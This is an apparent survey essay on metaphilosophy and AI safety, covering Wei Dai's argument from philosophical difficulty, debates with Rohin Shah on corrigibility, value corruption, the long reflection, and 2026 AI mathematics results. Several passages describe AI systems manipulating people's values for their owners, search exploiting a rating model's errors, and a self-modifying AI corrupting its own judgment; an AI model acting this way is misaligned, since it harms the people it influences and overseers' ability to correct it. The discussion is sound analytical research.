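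One commenter thought that ordinary Bayesian learning could explain the confusion. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails. If someone began by thinking every bias equally likely, the tail increases the spread of her probabilities by about 40%, so it makes sense for her to stop and gather more data. This explains surprise among hypotheses she already has, but not how Maya, the mathematician with the box, could take seriously a possibility that the universal prior excludes.

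We could test whether people notice unfamiliar cases more often than programs do. Testing whether people then reason to the right answer is much harder, because for questions like the moral status of insects, we have no known right answer to compare theirs with.

Dai also describes philosophy as a general but painfully slow way of solving problems. Someone who spends a lifetime on a hard philosophical question has little chance of becoming justifiably confident of the answer. He therefore thinks philosophy is best used to find faster methods. People did this when they worked out how to do science instead of settling each scientific question by philosophical argument, and when they developed decision theory instead of philosophising about each decision. The next step would be to use philosophy to find a faster way of doing philosophy.

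Several readers doubted that this would be easier. One said we wouldn't expect much from somebody who can't understand mathematics and decides to work on meta-mathematics instead. Another pointed out that programming a robot to walk is harder than walking, and expected philosophers to find a general method only after solving many particular problems and seeing what the solutions had in common.

Dai replied that people can already do philosophy, though slowly, much as they can already walk. He added that a programmer with a good decision theory could build a machine to solve a decision problem she barely understands. That is true, but she must first know that the decision theory is good, and philosophers have mostly tested decision theories on particular cases such as Newcomb's problem.

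Another commenter denied that philosophers solve problems at all, saying they are good at asking questions and at separating out parts small enough for a science to answer, but terrible at finding answers. Others objected that philosophers propose answers all the time and fail only to convince each other.

AI Impacts' later essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* develops something like the first view into a proposed procedure. It treats philosophical reasoning as a set of mental algorithms for finding valid ways to divide up a subject. For example, a physicist can work without training in psychology because earlier philosophical work separated the two fields. This suggests a rough way to test a division, by checking whether specialists on each side can make progress while ignoring the other. No such specialists have yet taken over the questions of which prior to start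 with or what to value.

### Debate with no last round

Dai calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics, because mathematicians can settle any debate by producing a proof, perhaps followed by a round or two of corrections. A commenter explained that each step of a proof follows from agreed axioms and takes a short, fixed time to check, but in philosophy somebody may always think of a new objection to a step, and somebody else may then find a flaw in that objection.

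In the dispute over the sure-thing principle, Allais's counterexample led defenders to redescribe the outcomes, and the redescription drew a further objection. Dai suspects that no fixed number of rounds of objection and reply would settle every philosophical question.

He expresses this in terms of computational complexity, the study of how much time, memory or other resources a problem requires. If philosophy can solve any problem in some very large class, he argues, it must be at least as demanding as the hardest problem in that class. This is only an analogy, since computer scientists define such classes for precisely stated problems, and nobody has stated philosophy's problems that way. The contrast with mathematics is better supported, because anyone can observe how often mathematicians agree about a proof. The contrast may not be permanent, though. The same commenter suggested that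 philosophy might rest on axioms that we can't yet find, in which case it would become part of mathematics.

### A machine that may change its answer

Dai's most exact comparison is with the General Turing Machine, which Schmidhuber described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Schmidhuber's version can also edit what it has already printed, and it never has to stop running. It solves a problem if it changes its output only finitely many times and the last version is correct.

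Such a machine can answer the question that Turing proved no ordinary program can always answer, whether a given program will ever halt. A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its smaller divisors, as 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Every perfect number that anyone has found is even. Suppose a program checks the odd numbers in turn and halts if it finds a perfect one. The General Turing Machine then works as follows:

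1. It prints "no".
2. It runs the program step by step.
3. If the program halts, it changes "no" to "yes".

If an odd perfect number exists, the program will eventually reach it and the machine will change its answer to "yes". If none exists, "no" was correct from the start. Either way the last answer is right, but somebody who sees "no" after a billion steps can't tell from the machine whether that answer is final. A mathematician might prove that this program never halts, but Turing's result implies that no method will find such a proof for every program that runs forever.

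In this example, a "yes" is final. Schmidhuber gives another in which the machine may go from "no" to "yes" and back to "no", so neither answer is final while it is running. Philosophy seems closer to the second example. Many philosophers accepted that knowledge was justified true belief until Gettier described his cases, and someone may yet find a mistake in what philosophers have concluded from them.

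Scientists can also have a reliable method without knowing when they have reached the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) describes an ornithologist who knows that either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black. She starts with one hypothesis and switches whenever more than 70% of the swans she has seen are the other colour. She may switch many times, but if she keeps looking, she will eventually settle on the right hypothesis, because the exceptions run out.

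We can prove that her method works because we assumed that one of her two hypotheses was true and that she would see enough swans. Nobody has a comparable proof for philosophy. Philosophers might keep changing their minds forever, all settle on the same mistake, or settle on different views, like Ines and Tom.

Watching the debate for longer will not always reveal which of these will happen. Schmidhuber proved that no General Turing Machine can determine for every program whether its output will eventually settle, even if the machine may revise its verdict. Dai's comparison therefore shows how philosophy could be reliable even if nobody ever knows that a debate is over, but it is not evidence that philosophy is reliable.

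### Proposing, judging and changing one's mind

If a General Turing Machine were your only way to answer some very important questions, Dai says, you would try to understand how it works and copy it. If you couldn't, you might protect it from interference, which leads to proposals such as halting technological progress. Or you might train a machine-learning system to imitate it. But you might not be able to observe everything that affects its answers, and without understanding it you couldn't tell whether the imitation would eventually settle on the same answers.

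To make this difficulty concrete, Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose ideas, arguments and counterarguments, and they evaluate the ones they have. What they have considered also alters some hidden state in them, which changes how they propose and evaluate from then on. For example, Ines's friend proposed the case of the poisoner, Ines judged that it refuted her principle, and the experiments on medical decisions later changed how she judged the two drivers.

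One could train a system only on the second part. People would rate many arguments, the system would learn to predict their ratings, and a search program would look for the arguments with the highest predicted ratings. Dai thinks this has some chance of working, but he mentions in passing the danger that the search will find arguments that score well only because of the system's mistakes. Suppose 100 of a million candidate arguments are good, and the system gives the top rating to all of these and to one in a thousand of the rest. About 1,000 bad arguments then get the top rating, so only about one in eleven of the top-rated arguments is good.

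Dai is more worried about leaving out the other two parts. He thinks there are too few examples of people coming up with important new arguments to teach a system how to do it. A system trained before 1963 to evaluate arguments might have agreed with Gettier about his cases, but someone would still have had to think of them. The hidden state is a problem because people who give the same ratings now may react differently later. Ines and Tom began with the same judgments, so a system trained on those judgments could not predict which of them would keep assigning extra blame for bad results.

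Researchers could test some of this by training a system only on philosophy written before 1963 and seeing whether it produces anything like Gettier's cases. They could also check whether a system can predict how particular people will change their minds after a long argument. Failure would support Dai's view that imitation is very hard. But if a system succeeded, we would know only that it can reproduce what philosophers do, not whether they were moving towards the truth.

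### Trusting models that agree

A commenter named William_S questioned whether we could ever know that we had solved metaphilosophy. He suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning and comparing them with each other and with human reasoning not used to build them. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, we could act on an answer that most of them rated good and all of them rated acceptable, even if their own answers differed. He was optimistic that this would produce something good fairly early, but said his optimism was not well justified.

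Dai answered that the models could easily share an error that nobody knew to test for. For example, they might all fail on a class of philosophical problems that people haven't yet discovered. Suppose each of ten models has a 10% chance of getting a yes-or-no question wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they all share a flaw that leads them to the wrong answer, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%, and adding more models with the same flaw doesn't reduce it. Models that learned from the same human writings are unlikely to make independent errors.

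Researchers could measure how often such models make the same mistake in subjects where the answers are known, such as mathematics. They would still have to assume that the models' errors are about as independent in philosophy as in those subjects, and Dai objects that nobody can check this assumption for problems nobody has thought of.

He preferred to aim for understanding philosophy at least as well as we now understand mathematics or science. As a fallback, he imagined putting excellent AI researchers and philosophers somewhere safe and letting them work it out without time pressure. Both approaches would avoid errors that come from imitating people badly. But the group's members could share a blind spot too, and they would presumably accept a theory of philosophy because it convinced all of them, so the fallback would also rely on agreement.

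### Formalising competence

A year before Dai's essay, Alex Zhu had suggested that researchers in agent foundations were already turning part of philosophy into mathematics. The field tries to state precisely what good reasoning and decision-making would be for an artificial agent. Much of the work took place at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), where Yudkowsky worked. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* lists decision theory and uncertainty about logic among the field's problems. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that traditional models place the agent outside its environment, whereas a real agent is part of the world it reasons about.

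In *My take on agent foundations* (2018), Zhu writes that the aim of agent foundations is to specify formally what he calls metaphilosophical competence, so that people can say exactly what it would mean for a system to reason well, even if the system is a neural network that nobody can read. He compares this with the formal definition of a mathematical proof, which greatly improved people's understanding of mathematics. He rejects the idea that the aim is to build an AI out of modules for decision theory, logic and so on.

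His main example is logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. As in a Dutch book, traders bet against the reasoner at the prices its probabilities imply, here with $1 tickets on the statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose it forever charges 50 cents for tickets on a series of statements that mathematicians keep proving true. A trader who buys one ticket on each statement makes 50 cents each time, so the profits grow without limit and the reasoner fails.

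Zhu thinks this standard captures exactly what it means to avoid getting stuck in an error forever. The researchers also found an algorithm that meets the standard. It is far too slow to use, but Zhu values it as proof that the standard is achievable. The theorem is solid, but it concerns only the long run, so a reasoner can meet the standard and still be wrong for as long as anyone observes it. Also, traders can profit only if someone eventually settles their bets. A proof can settle a bet on a mathematical statement, but nothing comparable settles a bet on whether insects matter or which prior is right.

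Dai objected to the name. He took metaphilosophical competence to mean the ability to reason about what philosophy is and how to program it. Philosophical competence is the ability to tell good philosophical arguments from merely persuasive ones and to make progress on open questions. He thought the institute was doing philosophy on particular topics, and that it could solve every problem on its agenda without being able to build a philosophically competent AI.

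Zhu conceded that he had been using the term for a mixture of rationality and philosophical skill, but he suspected that enough of either leads to the other. He saw philosophy as a special case of science in which intuitions are the data and theories are the hypotheses. For example, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms express intuitions about rational choice, and expected utility is a hypothesis that fits them. In his view, philosophy differs from other sciences mainly in that its data are sparse and noisy. He suggested that a sufficiently rational AI would not get confused by philosophy the way people do.

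Dai found this plausible but was not convinced. He thinks that having good intuitions is an important part of being good at philosophy, but people's intuitions differ, and rationality does not obviously supply good ones. Williamson's advice to prefer simple theories has the same problem, since it helps a philosopher discard some intuitions as noise only if she can trust enough of the others. Dai also pointed out that a machine could work out what rationality requires and not act on it, as with a robot whose philosophy module is connected only to a loudspeaker.

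Another commenter thought Zhu put too much weight on formal guarantees, because people launching a rocket need calculus and orbital mechanics mainly to know what they are doing, and only secondarily to prove the rocket will work. A comment on *Another take on agent foundations*, a second post by Zhu from 2018, says that a self-modifying AI can usually do without a proof in advance, because it can evaluate each change afterwards and undo the bad ones. That is reasonable for a change that makes the AI slower or worse at a game, but less reassuring for a change in how it judges philosophical arguments, because the AI would use the altered judgment to evaluate the change.

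## Must philosophy be solved before advanced AI? The argument from philosophical difficulty, 2018–2024

An AI that makes itself worse at judging philosophical arguments may never detect the change. How much that matters depends on how much of the future depends on philosophy. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, Dai warned that a powerful AI guided by wrong philosophical ideas would probably waste an astronomical amount of value, and that people and AIs working together could do the same. Dai (2019) explains in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* why he thinks this will be hard to avoid.

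### Five ways to get philosophy right

His argument has three premises:

- A good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right.
- Even if everything else about AI goes well, people have thought of only five plausible ways to do that.
- Each of the five is likely to go wrong somewhere, because people are easy to mislead, AI developers compete with each other, and the world finds it hard to coordinate.

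Dai concludes that a good outcome is an even smaller target than it would otherwise seem. He gives these reasons for all five ways together, but his other writings show his worries about each.

People could answer the important questions in advance and program the answers into the AI. They would have to finish before the AI arrives, and philosophers had by then argued about Newcomb's problem alone for fifty years. (Carlsmith argued in 2026 against trying to solve these questions in advance.)

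People could instead solve metaphilosophy well enough to build an AI that does philosophy by itself. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, Dai judges that this may take at least several decades, based on the slow progress in metaethics and the philosophy of mathematics.

An AI could also learn philosophical reasoning from people, or consult simulated people. Dai doubts that imitation would capture how people invent new arguments or change their minds.

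The last two ways came from other people and made Dai slightly more optimistic. If everybody agreed, the world could stop technological progress after developing AI but before settling space, then spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy. Or developers could make AIs corrigible, meaning that they accept correction, redirection or shutdown by their users. Users who care about philosophy could then rely on their AIs to keep them safe and secure them a fair share of the universe until they find the answers. This works only if enough users care and nobody's ignorance causes a disaster in the meantime.

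Only one of the five has to succeed, so the argument is weaker than it first looks. If each had an independent 30% chance, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would work. But the chances aren't independent, because competition between developers would leave less time to answer the questions in advance, make a worldwide pause harder, and push companies to sell AIs that do whatever their users ask.

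One commenter thought Dai had just run out of imagination. Dai replied that when people have looked for a while and every plausible approach seems hard, this is some evidence that the problem is hard. The commenter accepted that, but offered a case from physics where such evidence misled people. The quantum theory of electromagnetism contains a mathematical inconsistency, and for years Soviet physicists rejected the whole approach because of it. Others carried on, and the theory became the most precise in physics, although the inconsistency is still there. AI developers might similarly do well without settling the foundations. But the physicists could check their progress by experiment, which philosophers can't do.

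Another commenter on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* suggests turning the philosophical questions that matter for AI into scientific ones, perhaps with AI's help. Neuroscientists might settle much of what philosophers now debate about consciousness, and evolutionary psychologists might do the same for ethics. The commenter admits that using AI to make AI safe is a chicken-and-egg problem, and that hypotheses about how morality evolved are far easier to invent than to test. Even with a well-tested account, people would still have to decide which of their evolved values to keep.

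### A fairly good future or the best one

William_S, who also suggested comparing models of philosophical reasoning, questioned the first premise. He said it may be quite easy to answer philosophical questions well enough for a pretty good future, but very hard to answer them well enough for the best possible one. He would be content with a future in which our descendants live happy lives, even if they miss some much larger opportunity.

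Some people think that our choices could influence universes far bigger or richer than our own, and Dai had this opportunity in mind. A civilisation that never works out whether this is true loses nothing if it's false, but if it's true, the civilisation might lose most of the value it could have created, however happy its members are. Dai accepted that there was a significant chance we would be lucky and lose nothing, but he didn't want to rely on it.

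William_S concluded that the argument is a reason to put more effort into philosophy, because we could otherwise lose a lot. He didn't think it shows that a pretty good future is out of reach without much more philosophical progress. This is a fair limit on what Dai's argument establishes, but people still need to answer at least some disputed questions to know whether their future is pretty good. For example, a world of happy people who farm trillions of chickens is pretty good if chickens don't matter and terrible if they do.

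### How AI could corrupt people's values

Dai's other answer to William_S was that AI could cause value corruption, which would threaten even a modestly good future. Value corruption is a change in someone's values caused by influences the person would reject on reflection. In 2018 Dai had described two ways AI could cause it, one accidental and one deliberate.

The accidental way starts from two known weaknesses of machine-learning systems, which cope badly with distributional shift and can be fooled by specially constructed inputs called adversarial examples. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar weaknesses. Suppose you are playing a game on a very powerful computer and find that the game has evolved creatures that seem conscious. May you switch it off? Would it be all right if you saved the game first, but never meant to resume it? Does it matter if identical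 creatures are living in another copy? Our moral feelings developed in a world with nothing like this, so Dai doesn't trust them here. Leaving the game running isn't a safe answer either, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

An AI sincerely trying to help could put people in new situations faster than their moral thinking could adjust. It could give them enormous power overnight or invent entertainments they couldn't resist. If someone asked it for the best argument on a moral question, it might search through millions and return one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. New technologies would cause some of these problems even without AI, but Dai expects AI to make them much worse.

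People's values could be manipulated deliberately whenever AIs have different owners or goals. Each owner would gain by using an AI to shift other people's values in a direction that suits the owner, even if those people lost more than the owner gained. Manipulating people is probably easier than protecting them, because an AI can learn to manipulate by trying things and checking whether people now believe or do what its owner wants. A defending AI has to tell manipulation from useful discussion and has no such simple test.

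Someone could protect herself by cutting off all contact with other people, since any of them might be passing on an AI's message. But she would lose the conversations that could improve her views. A person who is certain of a few simple values loses much less by blocking every message, because he doesn't think he has anything to learn. The contest therefore favours the people least willing to reflect.

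Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted the comparison with machine learning because people can reason explicitly and should often notice when a situation is too strange for them to trust their first reactions. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in environments very unlike those where humans evolved. Dai agreed that reasoning and gut feeling can check each other, but thought they sometimes fail together. He gave Nazism and cults as examples of people exploiting such failures in others, and expected AIs to be much better at it.

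Another reader saw reflection itself as the danger, because if a grand theory of society implies that a whole class of people has to die, our gut feeling against killing them keeps us safe. The reader is right about such theories, but gut feelings give little help with the creatures in the game.

A more basic objection is that it isn't clear how a person's values could be wrong. A program that labels a toaster "cat" is mistaken because the object is a toaster. If there are no moral facts, a person's values have nothing outside them to match. Dai had no formal answer. He suggested that our values make sense only in a small range of situations, that our responses outside that range are more or less random, and that it would be a mistake to treat a random response as what a person really wants.

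This is plausible for a response that changes from one day to the next. It is less helpful when an argument has permanently changed someone's values, because both education and brainwashing do that. The definition of value corruption depends on what the person would reject on reflection, but a brainwashed person may sincerely approve of the brainwashing, as Carlsmith noted about idealised values. To recognise corruption, an AI needs to know whose reflection counts and under what conditions.

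Dai objected to having a corrigible AI avoid the problem by asking its overseer whenever it was unsure, because the questions themselves could corrupt her. If the foundation director's view of chickens depends on what she has just seen or read, an AI that asks her about them partly determines the answer by choosing when and how to ask. In a fast-moving world, it would have to ask about many such things. If it avoided every question that might influence her, it would often have to guess or do nothing.

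### Could corrigible AI solve metaphilosophy later?

Shah first planned to write in his newsletter that he was most optimistic about corrigibility. In this approach, developers would make AI that does what its overseers want, enough of the overseers would care about philosophy, and together they would eventually answer the questions. He also wrote that he was very uncertain and that almost nobody was working on the problem. In a long exchange, Dai then tried to change his mind about whether the approach would "just work".

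Shah thought that overseers who cared about philosophy would know their values could drift. He expected the AI to take care not to corrupt them if they told it this and were cautious enough. He saw deliberate manipulation mainly as a problem of incentives, which policy might solve. Dai replied that competing companies would have to satisfy their customers, so the customers would need to be cautious too. If companies agreed to withhold dangerous uses, the technology might leak, or somebody else might reinvent it. If the AIs obeyed their overseers or the companies instead of the customers, those people would have tremendous power, which could corrupt them as well.

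Shah agreed that power was dangerous, but he still hoped that the overseers would keep most of it and that governments would stop customers from seriously harming others. He also pointed out that much of the problem has little to do with AI. A question that would corrupt an overseer would presumably corrupt her even if she thought of it herself, and people who don't know how to be cautious already have that problem. With a corrigible AI, she could first develop a theory of value corruption and have the AI hold back risky questions until the theory was complete.

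Shah then asked why the overseer and the AI couldn't work on metaphilosophy together, since any part of the job that people can do now should be easier with such an assistant. Dai answered that metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. If people have made little progress on it by the time they build AI as capable as themselves, the AI probably won't be much help with it, especially compared with how much it speeds up technology. New technologies would then keep putting people in unfamiliar moral situations before they knew how to think about them.

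Shah found two claims in this reply. The first is that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI. If so, it will be too hard whether or not people work on it now, so this is no argument for starting now. The second is that AI won't be able to help unless people have made progress first, which he saw no reason to believe. He also said that since technology already advances faster than philosophy, the question about speed should be whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it otherwise would.

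Dai gave three reasons to expect it would. The obvious way to automate philosophy, training a system on human judgments, seemed risky to him, and nobody had proposed a better one. Customers pay more for technical ability than for philosophical ability, so companies would spend more on developing it. And in science an AI can learn from experiments and real outcomes, which keep it from going far wrong, but philosophy has no equivalent.

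Shah accepted some of this but thought philosophy might even be easier to automate, because experiments are slow and give little data, while a great deal of philosophical writing is already online. He expected AI systems to develop roughly as humans did and to end up with a similar mix of abilities. Animals can do a little technology but no philosophy, which suggested to him that humans are only just capable of philosophy and that AI has more room to improve there. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong.

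Dai agreed that AI might become good at philosophy in this way, since humans did so for reasons nobody understands. But he thought it risky to count on, because without a theory of philosophy we couldn't tell whether an AI was improving our views or leading us astray. Shah called this a strong argument. He remained optimistic, but he had already removed his statement of optimism from the newsletter because he had no good arguments for it.

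Some of the disagreement can be tested. Philosophers could write pairs of arguments, one sound and one containing an error that nearly all of them recognise once somebody points it out. Shah's view would gain support if successive AI systems improved at finding these errors as quickly as they improved at programming. Dai's worry would gain support if they improved more slowly, or if training them to please users made their arguments more convincing but no sounder. The test wouldn't cover errors that all philosophers overlook, which are the ones Dai fears most.

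Shah's plan also depends on how quickly values could change while people waited. Dai's preferred safeguard, proposed in 2018, is an AI whose ultimate goal refers to what idealised people would conclude. These could be detailed simulations of people in a safe and supportive environment. Running the simulations would probably take too much computing power at first, so the AI would learn from actual people instead. If those people became corrupted, a sufficiently powerful AI could stop relying on them and work out the goal for itself.

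Dai wanted research on this to start early, because an AI that switched to this design later would probably not undo earlier corruption. Shah had doubts about the idea because he often trusted people actually in a situation more than simulated people reasoning about it from somewhere comfortable. Paul Christiano, whose own proposal relied on a simulated thinker, answered that the simulated people could choose to have any experience they thought would improve their judgment. They would still have to decide which experiences those were.

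### The long reflection

If nobody can be sure of solving these problems quickly, the world could give itself more time. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord call such a period the long reflection. Dai thinks he got the idea that it might last thousands or millions of years from MacAskill's description of it in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Dai thinks we will probably need at least a hundred years and are unlikely to need billions.

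In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord places the long reflection after humanity has made itself safe from catastrophes that could destroy its future. He thinks people can act before they complete moral philosophy, but that they should be confident enough about their broad aims before each irreversible step.

The case for waiting is that the delay would be short compared with the future it could improve. If civilisation could last a billion years, ten thousand years of discussion would take up 0.001% of that time. The discussion would be worthwhile if it helped people use the rest even slightly better.

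It is much harder to see how the world could do this. The agreement to wait would have to last longer than any government has, and the longer the reflection went on, the more chances someone would have to break it. A single group that left early could settle a large part of space according to its own views, and groups that are already sure of their values have the least reason to wait.

Whoever enforced the agreement would need great power over everyone else, and might use it to protect a conclusion they favoured. MacAskill acknowledged a version of this difficulty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). To stop any one set of values from becoming permanent, people may have to make some institutions permanent, and those institutions also embody values.

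Someone also has to decide who takes part. A group of only philosophers may share mistakes that other people would have caught, but including everybody would bring in people who would rather protect their beliefs than examine them. Most participants would be born after the reflection began, so the first generation would influence the result by how it raised the next. A few thousand years of debate could bring people closer to the truth, or just change their values many times over. Dai's worry about persuasion also applies if the participants use AI to help them think.

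Another commenter on Dai's argument suggested a looser version. Different groups would try out different answers in different places and periods, just as people change their minds over a lifetime, and nobody would act irreversibly on any answer. This needs less agreement than a single worldwide discussion, but somebody would still have to stop the irreversible acts, and people would dispute what one group may do in the meantime. A different commenter noted that if everyone controls a share of the universe, everyone may be horrified by what somebody else does with theirs.

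Shah thought a long reflection could get around the problem of corrupted values and hoped that corrigible AI would lead to one. Such a reflection would require the people controlling the AIs to agree to slow down when they had just become able to do almost anything.

### Why so few people work on it

By 2023 Dai was asking why so few people shared his interest in metaphilosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, he traced his interests from science at the age of 10 through the philosophy of science, probability and decision theory to metaphilosophy at 35. He moved to each new subject by asking what the previous one rested on, and each time 90 to 99% of the people who had shared his interest seemed not to follow. He had listened to every recent podcast he could find on the risks of AI, and nobody had mentioned metaphilosophy.

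He described four people he knew in AI safety without naming them. One expected that the first advanced AI would gain a large lead and, if it was safe, would hand the philosophical questions to digital copies of people. Another thought philosophical competence wouldn't be hard to build and had an idea for how to do so, but was too busy to publish it. A third kept metaphilosophy in mind while working on other things. The last considered it important and neglected but was better suited to getting AIs to do what people intend. Each position is reasonable for one person, but together they leave almost nobody working on the problem.

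Some readers thought Dai was overlooking people. One, a former philosophy graduate student, guessed that a few hundred people a year follow the same path into philosophy departments, then settle for good publications in a narrower field. The job market rewards them for defending their views firmly. A professor had told this reader not to point out interesting flaws in one's own argument, because reviewers who spot a flaw will want the paper published so they can write a reply.

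Others thought Dai had given people too little to join. New fields grow when somebody shows that their problems are tractable, and one reader said ten years of regular progress reports would have attracted at least a small following. A commenter who was building a company thought philosophers get lost when they reason for long without testing their ideas against the world, and would learn more by creating institutions. The commenter also expected AI to kill everyone soon unless governments acted, and so considered metaphilosophy important but less urgent.

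Dai answered that dying isn't the worst thing that could happen, and that an AI that obeys people could still lead to a terrible future if the people are unsafe. If campaigners win a pause that lasts only until AI reliably does what its users intend, solving that problem sooner leaves less time for philosophy. He also thought that, of all AI-related subjects, metaphilosophy was the one where his work was least likely to do harm.

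One reader who agreed with Dai about the danger of corrupted values thought that he overestimated how hard metaphilosophy is, because he was mistaking indecision for uncertainty. The two feel alike, but someone who is uncertain about a fact should look for evidence, while a student torn between law and music may need no more evidence and simply have to choose. The reader thought that philosophers face a similar choice, which no further fact can settle, between asking only questions they can make clear and relying on ideas such as objective reasons, which the reader thinks will always remain obscure.

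This would explain why some philosophical disputes never end. But it assumes there is nothing to discover, and a realist who believes in objective reasons would say the reader has mistaken ignorance for a free choice. Dai would need to know whether the realist or the reader is right before he could tell whether he is undecided or uncertain.

If the reader is right, people may have more reason to work on these questions before they build advanced AI. The commenter who was building a company had suggested that there might be no correct way to do philosophy. Somebody replied that people would then have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before handing the work to smarter machines. An AI can help find unknown facts, but in that case an AI that reasoned by other standards wouldn't be making a mistake that it could later discover and correct.

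## Can AI systems do philosophy? Arguments and evidence, 2023–2026

When Dai and Shah argued in 2019 about whether AI would be good at philosophy, they had hardly any systems to judge by. AI systems can now write fluent essays about free will and solve research problems in mathematics. Both sides can now cite examples, but the evidence about mathematics is far better than the evidence about philosophy.

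### Hands and landscapes

In January 2024 Dai compared AI's likely weakness in philosophy to its weakness in drawing hands. Image generators at the time could produce a convincing landscape but often drew hands with four or six fingers. He didn't think hands would be hard to fix in the long run, because anyone can recognise a badly drawn hand, and people understand how hands work and can always take more pictures of them. In 2025 he noted that the generators had become much better at hands.

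Dai thinks philosophy is hard for AI systems for many of the same reasons that hands were hard for image generators to draw. Good examples are scarce and make up little of the training data, and a lot of the text called philosophy is no help. But philosophy lacks what made hands fixable, because nobody can quickly produce more good examples or state the principles behind them, and it is hard to tell whether a system is improving.

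One reader doubted that the image generators were especially bad at hands. Perhaps they drew trees just as badly, and people noticed only the hands because small errors in hands are easier to see. If so, the comparison is more worrying for philosophy, since an AI could make philosophical mistakes as serious as a sixth finger and people might notice them no more than they notice a slightly odd tree.

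Dai also points out that we have partial formal accounts of ideal science, in Solomonoff's prior, and of mathematics, in logic and set theory. Both accounts have serious faults, but he knows of nothing comparable for philosophy, and he has challenged people who call philosophy a science to produce such an account. A comment on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* adds that people understand the nature of mathematics and science better than that of philosophy, which lets them formalise those subjects, make faster progress in them and build AI that is good at them.

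Another reader asked why AI wouldn't learn philosophy anyway, from the existing literature and people's ratings of its answers. The reader thought that if it didn't, people would notice and wouldn't trust it with power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Bad philosophy might look good, the reader granted, but so can bad economic policy. Dai replied that people can probably recover from a bad economic policy, whereas they might use new technology to make their present values permanent. That explains why philosophical mistakes could matter more, but not whether people would notice them, which depends on how people can check an AI's answers.

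### What mathematicians can check

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased model. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt.

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A philosopher would be very unlikely to withdraw three papers on free will within a day. Philosophers did accept Gettier's counterexamples quickly, but his paper is famous partly because such quick acceptance is so rare.

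For about 42% of the main results, OpenAI also supplied a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. This is especially useful when people can't follow the written argument. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found a paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. He also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the proofs without a Lean check.

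Even when a Lean proof is complete, a person has to make sure that the statement typed into Lean is the one mathematicians care about, because Lean checks only what was typed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a case involving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof didn't correspond to the argument in its paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that a formal check can't show that a result is new or important.

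The company reported that the model failed on thousands of its 4,000 problems. Those failures matter little if somebody can pick out the successes. But if a system answered 4,000 philosophical questions and got 400 right, nobody could safely act on any of the answers without knowing which ones were right.

Philosophers could use Lean to check some of their arguments. The same comment thread mentions the philosopher Edward Zalta, whose school aims to formalise ontology, the study of what exists. A computer could also check von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof about expected utility. But people who side with Allais dispute an axiom, not the proof, and no program can check whether a rational person must obey that axiom. If Chalmers is right about how easily philosophers can deny a premise, a machine that verified every inference would not settle most of their big disagreements.

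### If philosophy is one more science

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* sets out what would follow from Williamson's view that philosophy is no more exceptional than any other science. If philosophers and scientists use largely the same methods, an AI that can do science should be able to do philosophy. And if philosophy progresses through thousands of small contributions rather than through rare visionaries, many copies of an AI could work on parts of a problem at the same time. The post still concludes, with low confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right than Williamson. A shorter version published six months earlier leaned towards Williamson.

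One critic of that shorter version replaced "philosophy" with "religion" in the list of Williamson's claims and found that nearly all of them still sounded acceptable. The critic argued that calling a subject a science doesn't show whether the methods that automate science will work on it. Those methods rely on feedback. An AI that decided 2 + 2 = 5 would soon fail at almost everything, but one that decided it had a duty to spread some absurd doctrine might never run into trouble.

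The author replied that the list contained only Williamson's claims, not his arguments for them. Williamson takes the alleged differences between philosophy and science one at a time and tries to show that each is unimportant or rests on a wrong picture of one of the two fields. This is a fair defence of Williamson, but the difference the critic pointed out is harder to dismiss because it concerns how a learner discovers its mistakes. AI developers depend on such feedback more than human scientists do, since they train a system by scoring its answers a vast number of times.

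Mathematics also shows that a weakness in AI need not last. Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that language models used to be strangely bad at mathematics and that people gloated about it. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that a version of its Astra model had made progress on ten open problems, and that finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at its prices for an earlier model. AI's current mediocrity at philosophy could also be temporary. Dai's supporters can reply that mathematics was the easiest of the difficult subjects to improve at, because a system can try a proof and check whether it works.

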